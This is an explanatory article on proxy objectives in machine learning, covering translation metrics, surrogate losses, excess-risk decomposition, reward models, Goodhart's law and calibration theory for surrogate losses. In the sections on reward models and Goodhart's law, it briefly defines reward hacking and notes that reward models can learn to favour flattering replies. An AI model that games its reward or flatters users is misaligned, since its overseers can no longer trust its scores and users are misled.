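# Proxy Objectives in Machine Learning: The Gap Between the Loss That Is Optimised and the Task That Is Wanted

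## What a proxy objective is and where the gap arises

Machine learning builds a computer program, called a model, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it does well on examples. A computer has to be able to calculate how well the model does, so the people who build it pick a formula, called the objective, that turns its behaviour into a single number. An algorithm then changes the parameters to push that number down or up. People usually call the objective a loss when lower is better, and a reward or a score when higher is better.

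The formula is seldom what the builders want. A hospital that orders a translation system wants leaflets its staff can act on safely, while the formula behind the system may count matching words. A *proxy objective* is any formal criterion that someone optimises in place of what they want. Most trained systems rest on several of them, one stacked on another, so the distance between wish and model builds up in stages. Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, describe the early stages in a position paper about image generators. With the steps that follow in practice, the chain runs like this:

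1. The *final task* is what the makers of a system want from it. Usually it exists only in words.
2. *Criteria* are properties that a good solution ought to have.
3. The *task loss* is the formal measure that stands for the final task when someone judges the system, such as an error rate or a translation score.
4. The *surrogate loss* is an easier function that training minimises in place of the task loss.
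5. The *trained model* is whatever the algorithm returns.

### From the final task to the task loss

Suppose a hospital leaflet contains a warning whose reference translation (the version a human translator wrote) is "the patient must not take aspirin". The final task is a translation that a nurse can safely act on. Good translations tend to share many words with the reference, so shared words make a plausible criterion, and BLEU, a translation score from 2002, turns that criterion into a number. In the simplified form that Huang and colleagues describe, BLEU is the percentage of a candidate's words that also occur in the reference. Now compare two candidates:

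- Candidate A, "the patient must take aspirin", has 5 of its 5 words in the reference, or 100%.
- Candidate B, "aspirin is forbidden for this patient", has 2 of 6, or 33%.

Word overlap ranks the dangerous sentence first by a wide margin. The full BLEU formula also counts runs of neighbouring words, but counting pairs doesn't help B, because three of A's four pairs occur in the reference and none of B's five do.

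The score was calculated correctly and the criterion was reasonable, but overlap gives "not" the same weight as "the", and gives no credit for "forbidden", which carries the same meaning in another form. This is the specification gap, in which the task loss omits something that belongs to the final task. A designer could penalise lost negations, but the next leaflet might then have 100 milligrams where the reference has 10, and overlap would count that as only one wrong word among many.

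Huang and colleagues write that if a task loss contains enough relevant criteria, the hope is that a model which minimises it will also do well on the final task. This can only be a hope, because nobody can check whether a list of criteria is complete when the task itself has not been written down. A designer who uses several criteria must also decide how to combine them. The common method is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each criterion by a fixed weight and adds the results, but the designer may choose the weights badly. The alternative is to consider the whole *Pareto front*, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another, and to choose among those.

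A single sentence written to break a metric shows that the metric can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. A metric that misranks one pair in a thousand may still be useful.

### One form for many problems

The same choice of a loss arises outside translation, though it can be hard to recognise. Statistical decision theory, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the mid-twentieth century, makes it explicit. The world is in some state $p$. Someone picks an action $a$, incurs a loss $L_p(a)$, and wants the action with the smallest loss. In machine learning, the state is the unknown probability distribution that produces the data, and the action is the choice of a model.

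Huang and colleagues use this framework to express structured prediction and generative modelling in the same form. Structured prediction means predicting an output with many linked parts, such as a sentence, a ranking or an image mask. Generative modelling tries to produce new data, such as pictures, that resemble existing data. The framework also covers training on rewards and ordinary classification, which is the simple case where the output is a single label.

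| Problem | State of the world | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Distribution of inputs and labels | A rule that gives each input a label | Expected number of errors per example |
| Structured prediction | Distribution of inputs and structured outputs | A rule that gives each input a whole output | Expected structured loss, for instance one based on word overlap |
| Generative modelling by likelihood | Distribution of the data | A distribution from which to draw new samples | Negative expected log-likelihood |
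| Generative adversarial network | Distribution of the data | A generator of new samples | How well a second network can tell samples from data |
| Training on rewards | Distribution of situations or prompts | A model that acts or answers | Negative expected reward |

Prediction problems share one formula, the expected loss:

$$L_p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

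Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $y$ is the right answer, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples that could occur, weighted by how likely they are. If $\ell$ is 0 for a correct output and 1 for any other (the 0-1 loss), the expected loss is the error rate.

A generative model has no right answer to compare with. It assigns a probability $q_\theta(x)$ to each possible piece of data, and the standard way to train it is to maximise the *log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability it gives to real data:

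$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

This has a second reading. A *divergence* is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the most widely used is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\right]$$

The log ratio in the KL divergence equals $\log p(x) - \log q_\theta(x)$. The first term doesn't depend on the model, so maximising the log-likelihood also minimises the divergence.

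For rewards the average runs over the model's own outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\; y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ in situation $x$. The change looks small. But a model trained on log-likelihood gets its marks on data that already exist, while a model trained on rewards gets its marks on whatever it comes up with, including outputs that the designer of $r$ never thought about.

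The builders chose every entry in the table's last column. This is more obvious with BLEU than with log-likelihood, which many people treat as the neutral default. Huang and colleagues point out that the KL divergence only compares probabilities, so a designer can't use it to specify that a blurred digit is worse than a slightly bent one. In a generative adversarial network, they argue, the designer can partly do this through the second network, whose architecture determines which differences it can detect.

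The framework is limited because it assumes that the state $p$ does not depend on the action chosen. A recommender system that changes what its users like to watch breaks this assumption, since the choice of model then alters the distribution used to judge that model.

### From the task loss to the surrogate

A task loss that everyone agrees on may still be impossible to minimise. Training usually works in small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the direction in which a slight change to the parameters would lower the loss, then moves them that way. This doesn't work with the error rate, because a slight change usually alters none of the model's answers, so the error rate stays constant between sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues note that finding the minimum by other means is often infeasible even in simple cases. Structured prediction is harder still because there are so many possible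 outputs. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words.

Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss that is easier to optimise. In a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a common surrogate is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $s$ is the model's score for the positive class. This loss falls smoothly as the score moves in the direction of the correct label, so the algorithm always has a slope to follow.

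For a translation system the usual surrogate is the negative log-likelihood of the reference, word by word. (The same formula was the task loss for generative models above. Whether a formula counts as task loss or surrogate depends on the job it does.) Suppose two models meet the aspirin sentence. The first gives probability 0.9 to five of the six reference words, but only 0.1 to "not", with 0.9 on "take" in its place. The second gives 0.6 to each of the six. Their negative log-likelihoods are

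$$-5\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 \approx 2.83 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -6\ln 0.6 \approx 3.06$$

so the first model has the better surrogate loss. Now let each model write down its likeliest word at every step. The second reproduces the reference exactly. The first leaves out "not" and goes on, in all likelihood, to tell the nurse that the patient must take aspirin. The surrogate and the task loss disagree here even if the task loss is as strict as it could be and accepts only an exact match.

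The surrogate and the task loss agree when the surrogate reaches its minimum, because a model that gives probability 1 to every right word in a sentence has a negative log-likelihood of 0 and makes no errors on that sentence. More generally, a surrogate is *consistent* with a task loss if driving the surrogate to its minimum also drives the task loss to its minimum, and mathematicians have proved this for some pairs of losses. A *calibration function* specifies how closely one must minimise the surrogate to bring the excess task loss below a given level. This is important because, in practice, training stops before the surrogate reaches its minimum.

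### From the surrogate to the trained model

How far above, and why, is the best understood part of the chain. Write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$. Four models are involved:

- $f^*$ is the best model of any kind.
- $f^*_F$ is the best one within the family $F$ that the builders have decided to search, say all settings of one neural network.
- $f_n$ is the member of that family with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples.
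- $\tilde f_n$ is what the algorithm returns, having come within some tolerance $\rho$ of that lowest average.

The *excess risk* is the distance in expected loss between the last of these and the first. Statisticians had long split it into two terms, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the third in 2007:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(f^*_F)-R(f^*)\big]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(f_n)-R(f^*_F)\big]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)\big]}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

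The outer average is over the random draw of the training set. Approximation error arises when the model family is too small to contain the ideal model. Estimation error arises from judging models on a sample, and optimisation error arises from stopping before the average loss on that sample reaches its minimum.

Reducing one term tends to increase another or require more computation. A larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because more candidates can look good by chance. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. For families with $d$ parameters that enter linearly, Bottou and Bousquet bound the sum of estimation and optimisation error by a constant times $\rho + \sqrt{d/n}$. Halving the $\sqrt{d/n}$ term takes four times as many examples. Once $\rho$ is well below $\sqrt{d/n}$, further minimisation on the training set hardly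 improves the bound. They call this bound pessimistic and derive faster rates under extra assumptions.

They also compared four training algorithms under a fixed time budget. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example, is a poor optimiser by ordinary standards. But in their analysis, the stochastic methods gave the best expected loss, because they saved time by optimising less precisely and could process more data. The result applies to convex losses and linear families of models, so it doesn't transfer directly to large neural networks. It does show that even when the loss formula is exactly right, lowering the training loss is not the same as lowering the expected loss.

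Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, restate the decomposition and mark all three terms as zero or positive. That seems wrong for the third term. $f_n$ has the lowest loss on the training sample, but not necessarily the lowest expected loss, so an algorithm that stops early can return a model with a lower expected loss than $f_n$. Engineers often stop early for this reason. The correction does not change their main point, which is that in any realistic setting the trained model falls short of the objective it was meant to satisfy.

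The decomposition also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will later work, but real datasets are often skewed. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that had learned to recognise insects in natural photographs but could fail when the insects appeared against unusual backgrounds, because it had associated foliage with insects. The penalties in its loss were correct, but the training images could be classified by either the insects or the foliage, and the model learned to use the foliage.

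All three terms measure distance in the same loss. If that loss is the surrogate, their sum is the excess surrogate risk, which contains no information about BLEU, let alone about the nurse. Maier and colleagues write the developer's intent as a second function beside the formal objective, and observe that bounding the excess of one does not bound the excess of the other. No matching decomposition covers the whole chain, because the final task has no units.

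They also call misspecification inevitable. That is hard to dispute for broad aims such as "be helpful and truthful", since people disagree about what the words require and are inconsistent themselves. The claim looks too strong for narrow aims. For example, the error rate on handwritten digits leaves out very little that a post office would want from a digit reader.

### When the objective is itself a trained model

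Broad aims are where designers have mostly given up writing the formula by hand. To train a language model to give answers that people like, a developer collects comparisons in which someone has seen two answers to a prompt and picked one, and fits a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

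$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The developer chooses the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most likely, then uses $r_\phi$ as the reward $r$ to train the language model.

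The whole chain now runs twice, first for the reward model and then for the language model. In the first run, "answers that people pick in a comparison" replaces "answers that are good for people", though people sometimes pick a reply because it is more flattering. The reward model then learns those choices from a finite sample, with its own approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, which is why Maier and colleagues count it as another imperfect proxy. In the second run, the language model is trained on the reward model's scores, so the reward model's errors become part of its specification.

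### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from central banking. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how the demand for money in Britain depended on incomes and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct controls on credit in 1971. Lending and the broad money supply then grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relationship for broad money broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and the worst failure was almost always for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

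Goodhart made this the basis of a joking footnote for a conference in Australia in 1975. Goodhart (2006) gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know a later, broader version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, quotes it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

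Taken literally, the later wording is false, or at least far too sweeping, since error rates have been targets for decades and remain quite good measures. The 1975 wording is more careful because of the words "tend to", and it includes the two ingredients that matter for machine learning, a correlation between two quantities and pressure on one of them. Both are present wherever one objective in the chain is substituted for another. The task loss correlates with the final task, the surrogate with the task loss, and the average over the training set with the expected loss, and in each case training puts pressure on the substitute. Maier and colleagues likewise apply the law both to the gap between objective and intent and to the gap between training sample and population.

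Approximation and optimisation error leave the model short of its objective without replacing that objective. Incomplete optimisation also puts less pressure on the proxy, so a model that scores worse on the formal objective can be better for its users. *Overoptimisation* is training or selection past the point where a rising proxy score stops improving the true objective. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score on the formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. There are now formal results on whether optimisation pressure on a proxy must lead to failure, and how quickly, including those in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

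In Goodhart's original setting, banks changed their behaviour when the rules changed. People can respond to machine learning systems in the same way. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a predictor that is fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their own data at a known cost. A loan applicant, for example, might do this after learning what the scoring system rewards. These alterations make the predictor biased, even though its training data were clean. Hennessy and Goodhart also derive a fitting procedure that accounts for manipulation in advance, but it requires knowing the cost of manipulation.

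Most of the time no one is gaming the proxy, and the pressure on it comes from the optimiser alone. Different kinds of evidence about the effects of this pressure cover different parts of the chain. Proofs can settle whether minimising a surrogate also minimises a task loss, because both are formulas, and theorems about strong optimisation can show what follows if proxy and goal differ in some assumed way. A counterexample like the aspirin pair shows that a gap is possible at a given link. Experiments that change the training loss but keep the model isolate the effect of the surrogate, and experiments on combined objectives isolate the effect of the weights. To watch the specification gap widen during training, researchers need a setting where they know the true objective, which they generally have to construct. Studies that compare metrics with human judgement test the link between task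 loss and final task on real outputs. Observations of systems in use test the entire chain at once, so it is often hard to tell from them which link failed.

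## Proofs that minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the task loss

For two-class problems, mathematicians have an almost complete account of when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the task loss. Problems whose outputs have many parts, such as sentences or rankings, are harder, because a surrogate can be consistent with the task loss and still need impractically many examples.

### Why nobody minimises the error rate directly

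A binary classifier can give each input a score $s$ and predict the class $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise. If the true label is $y$, the margin $m = ys$ is positive when the prediction is right. The 0-1 loss is 1 for $m \le 0$ and 0 for $m > 0$. For many families of models, finding the member with the fewest mistakes on a training set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every dataset. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, mention efficient algorithms for minimising the 0-1 loss directly, but these rely on assumptions about the data that they call unrealistic.

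The step is usually replaced with a convex function $\phi(m)$, one whose slope never decreases. In a linear model, every local minimum of the average of such a function over the training set is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill approaches the lowest value. This does not hold for neural networks, because their scores are not linear in their parameters. Common choices are the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$, used in support vector machines; the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, used in logistic regression; and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, used in AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers.

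| Margin | 0-1 | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 7.39 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Under the exponential loss, one example with margin −2 has a larger loss than seven examples with margin 0 combined, although the 0-1 loss counts each of the eight as one mistake. A model can therefore lower its surrogate loss while raising its error rate, by replacing one bad mistake with several slight ones.

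### Calibration and the psi-transform

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when the two losses nevertheless agree at the minimum. Their method is to look at one input at a time. Let $q$ be the probability that its label is $+1$. For example, if 70% of the patients with a certain record have a disease, then $q = 0.7$, and the best possible classifier predicts the disease for all of them. A model that gives this record the score $s$ has the expected surrogate loss

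$$C_q(s) = q\,\phi(s) + (1-q)\,\phi(-s).$$

Let $C^*(q)$ be the lowest expected surrogate loss over all scores, and $C^-(q)$ the lowest over scores that do not have the right sign. The loss $\phi$ is *classification-calibrated* if $C^-(q) > C^*(q)$ whenever $q \ne 1/2$. In other words, predicting the less likely class always keeps the expected surrogate loss above its minimum.

How much a score of the wrong sign increases the expected surrogate loss depends on the surrogate. When the positive label has probability $q = 0.7$, the best score under the exponential loss is $\tfrac12\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.42$, with an expected loss of $2\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3} \approx 0.917$. Any score of the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least 1, an increase of at least about 0.083. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.6. A score of the wrong sign again has an expected loss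 of at least 1, so the increase is at least 0.4.

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss $\phi$ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative slope there. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition. The paper also gives an example that fails, $e^{-2m}$ for $m \le 0$ and $e^{-m}$ for $m > 0$, which is strictly convex and always decreasing but has a kink at 0. For any input with $q$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises the expected surrogate loss is exactly 0, which does not indicate which class is more likely.

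The *psi-transform* turns the cost of being wrong into a function of $z = 2q-1$. This is the extra error that comes from predicting the less likely class when $q$ is above one half (0.7 instead of 0.3, so $z = 0.4$, for the patients above). For a convex calibrated loss,

$$\psi(z) = \phi(0) - C^*\!\left(\tfrac{1+z}{2}\right),$$

which gives $|z|$ for the hinge loss and $1-\sqrt{1-z^2}$ for the exponential loss. The main theorem then holds for every model $f$ and every distribution of the data:

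$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*.$$

Here $R$ is the error rate, $R_\phi$ is the expected surrogate loss, and the starred terms are the lowest values that any function could reach. At every input where $f$ picks the less likely class, its expected surrogate loss is at least $\psi(|2q-1|)$ above the minimum for that input. Averaging over inputs gives the inequality, because $\psi$ is convex and so the average of $\psi$ is at least $\psi$ of the average.

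Suppose training has brought the surrogate risk to within 0.02 of its minimum. With the hinge loss, the error rate is then within 0.02 of the best possible. With the exponential loss, the bound $z$ on the excess error rate satisfies $1-\sqrt{1-z^2} = 0.02$, which gives $z \approx 0.20$, so the model could make up to 20 more mistakes per hundred examples than the ideal classifier. To guarantee an excess error rate of at most 0.02 with the exponential loss, training would have to reduce the excess surrogate risk to about 0.0002. For an excess surrogate risk of 0.02, the logistic loss also gives a bound of about 0.20.

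Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this form exists. For example, suppose every input has a 60% chance of a positive label and the model scores all of them just below zero. The model is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, but its excess surrogate risk under the exponential loss is only 0.0202.

Real data are rarely that close to a coin toss. If every input has one class with a probability of at least 90%, then $|2q-1|$ is at least 0.8 everywhere, and $\psi(0.8) = 0.4$ for the exponential loss. Each unit of excess error then adds at least half a unit of excess surrogate risk, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 limits the excess error to 0.04 instead of 0.20. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement for distributions where few inputs have a class probability near one half.

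It would be a mistake to conclude that everyone should use the hinge loss. As Mahdavi and colleagues point out, the inequality leaves open how hard it is to reach a given excess surrogate risk, and 0.02 on one loss may take far more data or computing time than 0.02 on another. They studied a smoothed hinge loss,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\big(1+e^{\gamma(1-m)}\big),$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ makes a smoother curve. Smoothness speeds up optimisation and can tighten the bound on estimation error, but it weakens the link to the error rate. Their lower bound on the transform is $|z| - \frac1\gamma\log\frac{1}{|z|}$. At $z = 0.2$ it equals 0.184 for $\gamma = 100$, but only 0.039 for $\gamma = 10$, and it is negative, hence useless, for $\gamma = 5$.

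### Outputs with many parts

With more than two classes, some popular surrogates stop being consistent. A structured predictor usually has a *score function*, which gives every possible output $\hat y$ a score $f_{\hat y}$, and it returns the output with the highest score. If $L(\hat y, y)$ is the task loss for predicting $\hat y$ when $y$ is right, the *structured hinge loss* is

$$\max_{\hat y}\big(f_{\hat y} + L(\hat y, y)\big) - f_y,$$

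which is zero only when the right output beats every other output by at least the loss of confusing the two. The *log loss*, which is the negative log-likelihood again, is

$$\log\Big(\sum_{\hat y} e^{f_{\hat y}}\Big) - f_y.$$

Suppose a sentence has three acceptable translations, which human translators choose with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and let the task loss be the 0-1 loss. If all three get the same score, the expected structured hinge loss is 1. Raising the score of the most likely translation by $t$, for $t$ up to 1, increases the expected loss to $0.4(1-t) + 0.6(1+t) = 1 + 0.2t$. No other scores bring it below 1, so a three-way tie is a minimum, and the model may return any of the three translations. The same failure occurs whenever no output has a probability of at least one half, and a long sentence hardly ever has an output that probable.

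The log loss does not have this problem, since the scores that minimise it are the logarithms of the true probabilities, so the most likely output always scores highest. But the most likely output is the right answer only under the 0-1 loss. For example, a system might have to tag each of two words as 0 or 1, with a task loss equal to the share of wrong tags, known as the Hamming loss.

| Output | Probability | Expected Hamming loss |
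|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

A model that has minimised the log loss returns 11 because it is the most likely pair, but 01 has the lowest expected share of wrong tags. Someone could keep the fitted probabilities and search for the output with the lowest expected task loss, but that search can take a lot of computation when outputs are long.

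Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, built a surrogate that is consistent with any task loss, provided that the number of outputs $k$ is finite. Their quadratic surrogate is

$$\Phi(f, y) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\hat y}\big(f_{\hat y} + L(\hat y, y)\big)^2.$$

A squared error is smallest on average at the mean, so the best score for each output is minus its expected task loss. In the example, these scores are −0.55, −0.35, −0.65 and −0.45, and the highest belongs to 01. (Speech researchers have tried a related idea, in which a network learns to estimate the task loss.)

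### What consistency costs

The calibration function plays the same role for structured outputs as $\psi$ does for two classes. Its value $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest excess surrogate risk that a model can have on any single input, under any distribution of labels, when its excess task loss on that input is at least $\varepsilon$. If the surrogate risk is within $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ of its minimum, the excess task loss is guaranteed to be below $\varepsilon$. When $\kappa$ is not convex, the guarantee uses a convex function that lies below it. A larger $\kappa$ is better because training can stop sooner.

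For the 0-1 loss, Osokin and colleagues find $\kappa(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2/4k$. To see where this comes from, suppose only two outputs have any chance of being right, with probabilities $\frac12+\frac\varepsilon2$ and $\frac12-\frac\varepsilon2$. Their best scores differ by $\varepsilon$. Moving each of them by $\varepsilon/2$ makes them tie, and the wrong one can win. The surrogate averages squared errors over all $k$ outputs, and only two of them have changed, so the mistake costs just

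$$\frac{1}{2k}\cdot 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}.$$

A sequence of 20 binary labels has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible values, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the surrogate risk must come within about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ of its minimum.

Besides switching to the Hamming loss, we need to constrain the model's scores. Osokin and colleagues prove that if all $k$ scores can vary freely, $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/2k$ for the Hamming loss too, and for any other task loss that behaves like a distance. For $T$ binary labels, the natural constraint is to make a sequence's score the sum of scores for its positions, plus a constant. With $T = 20$, the model then learns 21 numbers per input instead of about a million.

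With this constraint the calibration function becomes $\varepsilon^2/8T$. An error can no longer be confined to the scores of two outputs, because changing the score of one label shifts the scores of every sequence. A given task error adds least to the surrogate loss when it comes from small errors at all $T$ positions, and even then the scores of nearly all sequences change a little.

For the Hamming loss with 20 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the surrogate risk has to come within 0.00006 of its minimum, a tolerance about 26,000 times looser than for the 0-1 loss. The required precision, measured as $1/\kappa$, is of order $|\mathcal{Y}|/\varepsilon^2$ for the 0-1 loss and $\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|/\varepsilon^2$ for the Hamming loss, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of outputs (the $k$ above). With 20 labels, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is 1,048,576 and its base-2 logarithm is 20.

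To turn these orders into sample sizes, Osokin and colleagues combine the calibration function with the convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent, because the calibration function has no natural scale: multiplying the surrogate by ten also multiplies $\kappa$ by ten. Their bound on the number of steps, each of which uses one new example, grows with the square of $DM/\kappa(\varepsilon)$, where $D$ limits the size of the best parameters and $M$ the size of the gradients. They estimate $DM$ to be of order $k$ for the 0-1 loss and $(\log_2 k)^3$ for the Hamming loss. Leaving out constants, this makes the bounds $k^4/\varepsilon^4$ and $T^8/\varepsilon^4$. With $T = 20$ labels, the numerators are about $10^{24}$ and $2.6\times10^{10}$. These are worst-case bounds, and learning 20 labels doesn't require 26 billion examples, but there is a real difference between the first bound, which grows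 exponentially with the number of labels, and the second, which grows polynomially.

The comparison also makes the Hamming loss look somewhat better than it is. With an excess Hamming loss of 0.1, every sequence of 20 labels could contain two wrong ones, so that no sequence is entirely correct.

Osokin and colleagues also assume that the chosen family of models contains a minimiser of the surrogate risk. Their exact results cover the quadratic surrogate with a few simple task losses. Most practitioners, however, train with the log loss and judge translations by scores such as BLEU, for which the paper computes no calibration function. Osokin and colleagues only conjecture that their method extends to common ranking losses.

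Search engines commonly learn one score for each of $r$ documents and then sort the documents by score. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, prove that for two standard ranking losses, pairwise disagreement and mean average precision, a consistent convex surrogate requires a number of learned functions that grows at least with $r^2$. For 100 documents, that means roughly 10,000 functions instead of 100, ignoring constants. No convex surrogate that learns only $r$ scores is therefore consistent with either loss, although some other ranking losses have consistent surrogates with $r$ scores.

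### When an inconsistent surrogate is the better choice

If consistency can slow optimisation this much, giving up some of it may be sensible. Osokin and colleagues call a surrogate consistent up to level $\eta$ if its calibration function is positive for every $\varepsilon$ above $\eta$ and finite for some of them. Ordinary consistency has $\eta = 0$. When $\eta$ is larger, minimising the surrogate can stop improving the task loss before the task loss reaches its optimum, but it may reach that stopping point much faster.

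Suppose a shop sorts a million products into 10 equal departments. Putting an item in the wrong department has a task loss of 1, and choosing the wrong product within the right department has a task loss of 0.04. A consistent approach with unconstrained scores has a calibration function of at most $\varepsilon^2/2{,}000{,}000$, which is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The shop could instead give all products in a department the same score. The calibration function is then zero up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$, so minimising the surrogate can still leave an excess task loss of up to 0.02. Beyond that it is of order $(\varepsilon - 0.02)^2/10$, or about 0.0006 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is tens of thousands of times larger than for the consistent surrogate. A model that can't distinguish products within a department may also have a best achievable loss up to 0.04 above the true optimum.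 The consistent surrogate would be better with unlimited data, but most shops would accept both drawbacks because their data is limited.

### Models that cannot represent every function

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues compares a model with the best of all measurable functions, which in practice means every rule anyone could write down, but real training searches a restricted family. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) note that the classical consistency results rely on correct specification, meaning that the family must contain a classifier as good as any outside it.

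A small example shows what can happen otherwise. Let the input be a single number $x$, equal to 1 for 80% of examples and to −10 for the other 20%, and let every label be $+1$. The family consists of the linear scores $s = wx$. A positive $w$ gets the 80% right, so the lowest error rate in the family is 20%. For $w$ between 0 and 1 the hinge loss is

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.2(1+10w) = 1 + 1.2w,$$

which rises as $w$ moves away from zero, and larger values of $w$ only make it worse. On the negative side it falls to 0.88 at $w = -0.1$, where the distant 20% are right and everything else is wrong. Perfect minimisation of a calibrated surrogate has produced an error rate of 80%. The theorem still holds, because the rule "always answer $+1$" has no errors and a hinge loss of 0, and the trained model is far from both. Adding a constant term to the linear model would repair this particular case.

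Ben-David and colleagues studied linear classifiers without assuming correct specification in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012). Let $\nu$ be the share of examples that the best linear classifier gets wrong or gets right by less than a margin $M$. The best general guarantee for a convex surrogate is an error rate of order $\nu/M$, and the hinge loss is optimal among convex losses for guarantees of this kind. Ignoring constants, if $\nu$ is 1% and $M$ is 0.1, the bound is about 10%. If $M$ is 0.01, the bound is about 100%, which is useless. The paper also credits Long and Servedio with showing earlier that any algorithm that minimises a convex loss can be forced into a large error when $\nu$ is not small enough.

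Long and Servedio later required consistency only within a given family $H$ of models, and only on data that some member of $H$ labels without error. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reports that in Long and Servedio's 2013 experiments, some losses that had this property but were not consistent in the classical sense performed much better than a classically consistent loss. Classical consistency evidently does not reliably predict which loss will do best with a restricted model.

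Neither kind of consistency gives a guarantee for a model that has only come close to the minimum. *H-consistency bounds*, which Awasthi and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which Zhong develops at length, are meant to do so for a specific family:

$$R(h) - R^*_H + G(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\Big(R_\phi(h) - R^*_{\phi,H} + G_\phi(H)\Big).$$

The terms $R^*_H$ and $R^*_{\phi,H}$ are the lowest values within the family, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0) = 0$, such as $\Gamma(t) = t$ for the hinge loss. The terms $G(H)$ and $G_\phi(H)$ are *minimisability gaps*. Each is the difference between the loss of the best single model and the loss from choosing the best member of the family for each input separately.

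In the example with $x = 1$ and $x = -10$, some value of $w$ suits each input perfectly, so the gaps are 0.2 for the error rate and 0.88 for the hinge loss. For $w = -0.1$ the bound reads

$$0.8 - 0.2 + 0.2 \;\le\; 0.88 - 0.88 + 0.88,$$

or 0.80 against 0.88. The bound is correct and even fairly tight, but it doesn't prevent the failure. It moves the failure into the gap, which a developer usually can't calculate because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

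The family here is *complete*, meaning that its members can give any input any score. The terms for the best in the family therefore cancel, and the bounds reduce to the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues. The bounds are more informative for families with limited scores, and Zhong derives explicit ones for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

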